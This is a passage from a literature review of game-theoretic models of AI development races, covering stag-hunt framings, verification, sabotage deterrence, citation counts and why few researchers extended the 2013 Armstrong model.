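Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, and that the answer is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. They also point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one arrives. Some of the necessary work is also political, and faster chips don't make a legislature deliberate faster or help two governments trust each other.

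Their doubts about dominance are less conclusive. They suggest that a state might need to be 15 levels of capability ahead, not just one, to overpower a rival, and that theft or sabotage would make such a lead hard to keep. But they concede that better security could protect a lead, and that AI that speeds up AI research could quickly widen it.

The advocates' case is strongest when a rival is certain to race. In Katzke and Futerman's own game, a state facing such a rival should race too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what it should do. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state can influence its rival's choice. The practical question is then whether each state could tell that the other was holding back.

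Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They think arms control is rare mainly because inspections put a state's secrets at risk. They expect this problem to be small for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. The claim that it would look different seems weak, because companies also use large data centres to train the most advanced models they sell, so a satellite image wouldn't show what the owner was trying to build. Katzke and Futerman note that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

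States could also try to make racing fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that rivals should threaten to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, first by covert action or cyberattack and, as a last resort, with missiles. This lowers the payoff for racing alone without requiring either side to value cooperation. In the first row of the table of rankings, lowering that payoff from 4 to below 3 would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the threat would work for long, because better algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, and if projects became secure against hacking, missiles would be the only option left.

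### Can talk of a race start one?

In a stag hunt, each side's beliefs about the other can decide the outcome. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a state holds back if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. If belligerent speeches lower both sides' estimates from 40 to 30 percent, both race, although nobody's payoffs have changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would make no difference. People who say a race is inevitable are therefore usually describing a different game from people who say rhetoric is creating one. Rhetoric can also change the game, by convincing a rival that the winner will dominate.

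In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, and Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written about the language of an AI race since at least 2018, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain from a competitive policy exaggerated a foreign threat, though they think some of today's lobbyists believe what they say.

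There is fairly good evidence that the two governments aren't yet racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and noted that the United States had repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip exports to China. This evidence doesn't apply to the companies, which plainly compete.

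China's later actions are harder to predict. Rendall and colleagues limit their judgment to what China says and does in public, although Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would be very hard to hide. Governments may also be calm because they don't believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also leaves governments unprepared for AI that escapes control. A government that holds back only because it doesn't believe in superintelligence could start racing as soon as a new system convinced it otherwise.

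## How much follow-up there was, and why

Essays about racing often cite the 2013 model, but hardly any use its equations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list it among works that argue that racing developers will give up some safety for a competitive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues mention it in a footnote. Many people have read about the model, but few have changed it, solved it under new assumptions or tested it.

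### Citations

Crossref, a registry of publishers' articles and reference lists, listed 85 works that cited the model's 2016 journal version, according to a record stored in May 2026. That is eight or nine a year, which is respectable for a six-page article. But in March 2025, PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, showed 125 downloads and no citing works for the article by Armstrong and colleagues. The zero must reflect what the archive covers, since several papers on AI races had cited the article by then.

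Crossref's figure is probably too low as well. It leaves out works whose publishers didn't supply reference lists, along with most preprints, technical reports and forum posts. Most of the race models of 2026 are preprints, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which adopts the 2013 equations almost unchanged, is a technical report. The original by Armstrong and colleagues also exists as both a 2013 report, which has a separate record in Oxford University's repository, and an article. A database that treats the two as different works will divide the citations between them.

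### Extensions by period

Citation counts include both papers that rework a model and papers that mention it in passing, so the next table covers only papers that present a new mathematical model of rival AI developers. Each paper appears once, in the year of its first public version. A paper counts as extending an earlier model if it starts from that model's rules and changes some of them. The table excludes forum posts, essays with a payoff table, and experiments without a new model.

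| Period | Extensions of the 2013 model | Extensions of Han and colleagues' 2019 race | Other new models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018, after the original | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2019–2025 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 2026, to November | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The two extensions of the 2013 model are the windfall paper and one by Emery and colleagues, which adds luck. The 2019 race model has five extensions. The four early ones add penalties and rewards, networks, voluntary pledges, and private regulators. The fifth is the four-strategy model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their experiment.

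The only model from before 2019 is Naudé and Dimitri's contest, which first appeared as a working paper in 2018. The other models from 2019 to 2025 are Han and colleagues' race, the safety-performance trade-off, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing pact (2022), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The 2026 models are by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, Root, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh (two models).

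This method misses papers that later researchers rarely cite. It also leaves out a 2025 paper by Polborn that Fernández Domingos and Han mention, a 2021 paper by LaCroix and Mohseni that the windfall paper mentions, and Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries. Some classifications are debatable. Fudenberg and Koh write that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues enrich the 2013 game with market structure, so one could call that paper an extension, although it has its own equations. Adding missing papers or reclassifying debatable ones would change a few entries by one or two but leave the first row almost empty.

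The low count for 2013–2018 is probably close to right. The windfall paper, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all review earlier work on AI races, and the only formal model they name from between the 2013 report and 2019 is Naudé and Dimitri's contest. People did write about the subject in those years. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), for example, is a student essay that grew out of Allan Dafoe's seminar on the global politics of AI. Its author thanks Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, who published their essay on structural risk a year later.

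The follow-up was sparse and uneven. Nobody seems to have extended the model for eight years. Of the twelve models from the middle period, eight date from 2020 to 2022 and only one from 2024 or 2025.

### The refinements in the 2013 footnote

Armstrong and colleagues suggested several refinements in a footnote, but added that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". Later researchers have made some progress on all of them, mostly with different equations.

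| Refinement | Who has worked on it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy information about capabilities | Emery and colleagues (2022), with luck in who wins; Fudenberg and Koh (2026), with late news about rivals | Developers with only a rough estimate of a rival's capability |
| Different levels of enmity | Emery-Xu and colleagues (2023) and Jensen and colleagues (2023), with one of two developers fearing disaster more | Several developers that each mind some rivals' success more than others' |
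| Uncertain safety levels and outcomes | Choi and colleagues (2026), with imperfect safety tests | Developers that misjudge the odds of disaster |
| A dynamic process | Han and colleagues (2019); *Safety Not Guaranteed* and Stafford and Trager (2022); Fudenberg and Koh (2026) | The 2013 game itself, played over time |

The evolutionary models come closest to the approach proposed in the footnote, which is to follow the process that determines the outcome "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". In these models, that process is imitation. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also act over time, but their strategies still have to form an equilibrium.

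Unequal enmity is the easiest gap to fill. Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader has two rivals. It is 0.05 ahead of a friendly one, whose enmity is 0.1, and 0.2 ahead of a hostile one, whose enmity is 0.8. By the 2013 argument, a rival will undercut the leader if the leader's safety level is higher than the gap divided by that rival's enmity. The leader could therefore choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without being undercut by the friendly rival, but only 0.25 without being undercut by the hostile one. It has to choose 0.25, so its safety level depends on the more distant rival. This can't happen in the two-developer extensions, because each developer has only one rival.

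In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm doesn't know whether its own AI is safe, but it does know the probability. A race between developers that get the probability wrong could be much more dangerous. Suppose five equally capable developers all aim for a safety level of 0.8, but each ends up somewhere between 0.6 and 1, with every level equally likely. The developer with the fewest real precautions wins, and its safety level averages 0.67. The risk of disaster is therefore 33 percent, instead of the 20 percent everyone expected. With two developers, it would be 27 percent. Rendall and colleagues mention a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everybody.

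Gan studies uncertainty about safety in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, where a regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tests, committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety work also advances capability. But the model contains a single lab, so it can't be used to study how a wrong estimate would affect a race.

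### Variants that forum readers suggested

Readers discussing the 2013 paper online, soon after it came out and again in 2017, suggested other variants. One compared AI development to a bank run, in which either everybody stays calm or everybody rushes to withdraw. That would make the race a stag hunt, with one careful equilibrium and one reckless one. This reader wasn't sure that any fairly realistic model would have both equilibria, but in 2026 Fudenberg and Koh's model did, as did Roussel and colleagues'.

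The same reader wondered what would happen if developers made repeated choices that revealed their private beliefs about capabilities and risks, but feared that such a model would be too hard to solve. This variant is still largely missing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other, but both already know the hazard, so a firm that slows down may show that it is rational but can't reveal that it has discovered a new danger.

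Other readers objected that unsafe products damage a company's reputation, and one proposed adding a government regulator. Han and colleagues included customers who refuse unsafe products, and later evolutionary papers added penalties and inspectors. Researchers have done much less with the suggestion that a developer needs some safety to make its AI useful. Gan's paper comes close by modeling a single lab whose safety work can also advance capability, but nobody seems to have built a race model that includes the idea.

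### Who cites whom

Most of the modellers belong to one of three groups. Han and his co-authors use evolutionary game theory, Trager and his co-authors work on international relations, and most of those who published models in 2026 are economists. The three groups' reference lists are more alike than their equations.

Fernández Domingos and Han cite the widest range of work in their introduction: the 2013 model, the international-relations papers, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and the patent-race literature. But they build their model on their own group's earlier work. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* likewise reuses the group's earlier race model and changes only which players interact with each other.

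The economists cite less of the other groups' work. In *Racing to Ruin*, the only AI race models that Fudenberg and Koh discuss are those by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Two months later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh added *Safety Not Guaranteed* and the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues. They also thanked Dafoe, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, for helpful conversations, which may be how they learned of this work. Neither paper's literature review mentions the evolutionary models, though in 2019 these had already described races with both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh say the closest formal relatives of their own models are games about strategic experimentation, which have nothing to do with AI.

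Researchers also arrive at the same mathematics separately. Gan uses the same formula from contest theory as Emery-Xu and colleagues to decide who wins, but measures a lead in months rather than in score. Gan's accounts of earlier AI race models don't mention their paper, which had already analysed how the formula's main parameter affects risk. Gan does cite *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, which Emery-Xu co-wrote.

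Paolo Bova is the clearest link between the groups. He co-wrote the windfall paper, which extends the 2013 model and cites the evolutionary ones. The paper notes that a windfall clause could be added to Han and colleagues' race, but nobody appears to have tried it. Bova then worked with Trager's group on the safety-performance trade-off and with Han on private regulators.

### Possible reasons for the early gap

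Nobody can directly observe enmity or the importance of capability, and companies keep much of what they know about their own progress secret. Both problems are well documented, and together they largely explain why nobody has tested the models on real developers. Fernández Domingos and Han write that direct empirical evidence "remains limited". These problems explain the missing extensions much less well, because a theorist doesn't need data to add luck or a third developer to a game. Han and colleagues even gave the lack of data as their reason for turning to a model.

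The main result may also have seemed too obvious to develop. Armstrong and colleagues themselves call it "intuitively clear" that less enmity means less risk, and Gan describes competitive neglect of safety as familiar. People were surprised by the result that information can increase the danger. One forum reader singled it out in 2013, and Emery and colleagues examined it nine years later. This pattern fits the explanation, but the explanation remains an inference because no researcher has said that the model was too obvious to work on.

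A shortage of interested modellers is easier to document. Han or Trager co-wrote ten of the twelve models from 2019 to 2025, and Bova co-wrote an eleventh. If either Han's or Trager's group had chosen another subject, the count would have fallen by more than a third. Few people with the necessary skills seem to have taken dangerous AI seriously as a subject. It isn't clear that the skills themselves were scarce, since the 2013 model requires only basic calculus and economists had been solving much harder race models since the 1980s.

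Some of the work also stayed in drafts. Emery and colleagues marked their June 2022 version "Do not cite", and the journal version went online in November 2023. In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh were still citing *Safety Not Guaranteed* as a work of 2022. Drafts are harder to find and riskier to build on, so the models probably had fewer citations and successors as a result. But this can't explain a low number of extensions in the table, because the table includes drafts.

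The Future of Humanity Institute, which issued the 2013 report, closed in 2024, so its closure can't explain why nobody extended the model before 2019. The closure does coincide with the lull of 2024 and 2025, but two of the most active modellers worked elsewhere, Han at Teesside University and Emery-Xu at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute might have encouraged more work on the subject if it had survived, but nobody can check that.

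The reference lists show clearly that the researchers worked in separate disciplines, which explains why they kept starting again but not why so few started. The essays on structural risk probably drew some attention away from the models, because a game that ends with one winner can't represent a slow loss of human influence. Fudenberg and Koh list several influential works on AI competition from 2018 to 2020 that contain no formal model. It is unknown whether any of the people who wrote those works considered building one and gave up.

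Some people may have stayed away because they thought talk of a race was dangerous. EA Forum's *AI race* warns that describing AI as a winner-take-all contest could make cooperation harder. It adds that teams that hear about the model's result on information might become more secretive, which would hinder trust. Because of this worry, the windfall paper mostly uses "competition" instead of "race", but it was still published. Researchers who dropped the subject for this reason would have left no trace in the literature, so the size of the effect is impossible to judge.

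### What changed in 2026

The burst of work in 2026 did not follow any advance in measurement, which suggests that unmeasurable parameters were not what had held theorists back. Gan's most important numbers still come from judgments about risk, and Fudenberg and Koh prove most of their results without assigning any numbers. Companies didn't become open about their internal models either. Theorists instead represented that secrecy as a delay before rivals can see a new capability.

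The 2026 papers give a simpler reason for the work, which is current events. *Racing to Ruin* opens with Hassabis and Amodei saying in January that they would prefer a mutual slowdown. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* opens with Amodei's September essay calling for pacing and an open letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists. The paper is dated September 24, less than two weeks after the essay, so Fudenberg and Koh had presumably done much of the mathematics before they wrote that introduction. Gan's papers use the pacing proposals of August and September, and one of them also analyses the White House Accord.

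Earlier authors had also been responding to events. Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that companies' and governments' ambitions showed that a race had begun, and Stafford and Trager wrote in 2022 of a new era of competition between great powers. In 2013, the race was hypothetical. The lack of a visible race is therefore probably the best explanation for why so few models appeared before 2019, though this is an inference from the papers' timing and introductions.

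It doesn't explain the lull of 2024 and 2025, when AI companies were already competing fiercely. Part of the reason may be that models take a year or two to write. The question had also changed by 2026. The 2013 model is about how much safety developers give up if nothing stops them, and once that is known, a theorist has little to add. When company leaders said they would slow down if others did, they raised the question of whether rivals can restrain each other without an authority to enforce it, which economists have good tools for studying.

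The people writing the models also changed. Only one of the eight models from 2026 is by Han, and none is by Trager. Fudenberg, a newcomer to AI race models, had helped introduce models of multistage patent races in 1983, thirty years before the first AI race model, so the expertise had long existed. His arrival supports the view that the field had lacked interested researchers more than skilled ones.

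Software may also have made the work faster. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and then checked its output. Gan produced at least four related papers in 2026, one of which models a race between labs. One author's output isn't enough to show how much the software contributed, and Fudenberg and Koh's papers contain no comparable statement about using it.

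### More papers, but little shared construction

From 2019 to 2025, six of the twelve new models extended an earlier AI race model. In 2026, only one of the eight new models did, or two if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' paper counts as an extension of the 2013 game. More models appeared per year in 2026, but by this measure they built less on earlier work.

The measure puts new work at a disadvantage, because papers published within a few months of each other have had little time to be followed up. It also misses links between papers in the same group. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets firms resume after a pause, which *Racing to Ruin* had ruled out. Gan's papers use the same account of hazard and safety knowledge, so a reader can compare a single regulated lab with three competing ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* has language models play the same game that Fernández Domingos and Han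 gave to people, which makes it one of the few direct comparisons in the field.

There is much less follow-up between groups. One good project would be to add the unequal, partly hidden capabilities in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model to Fudenberg and Koh's game, where firms can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh already cite Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper. The combined model would test the idea of an evaluator that reports only whether developers have kept their promises.
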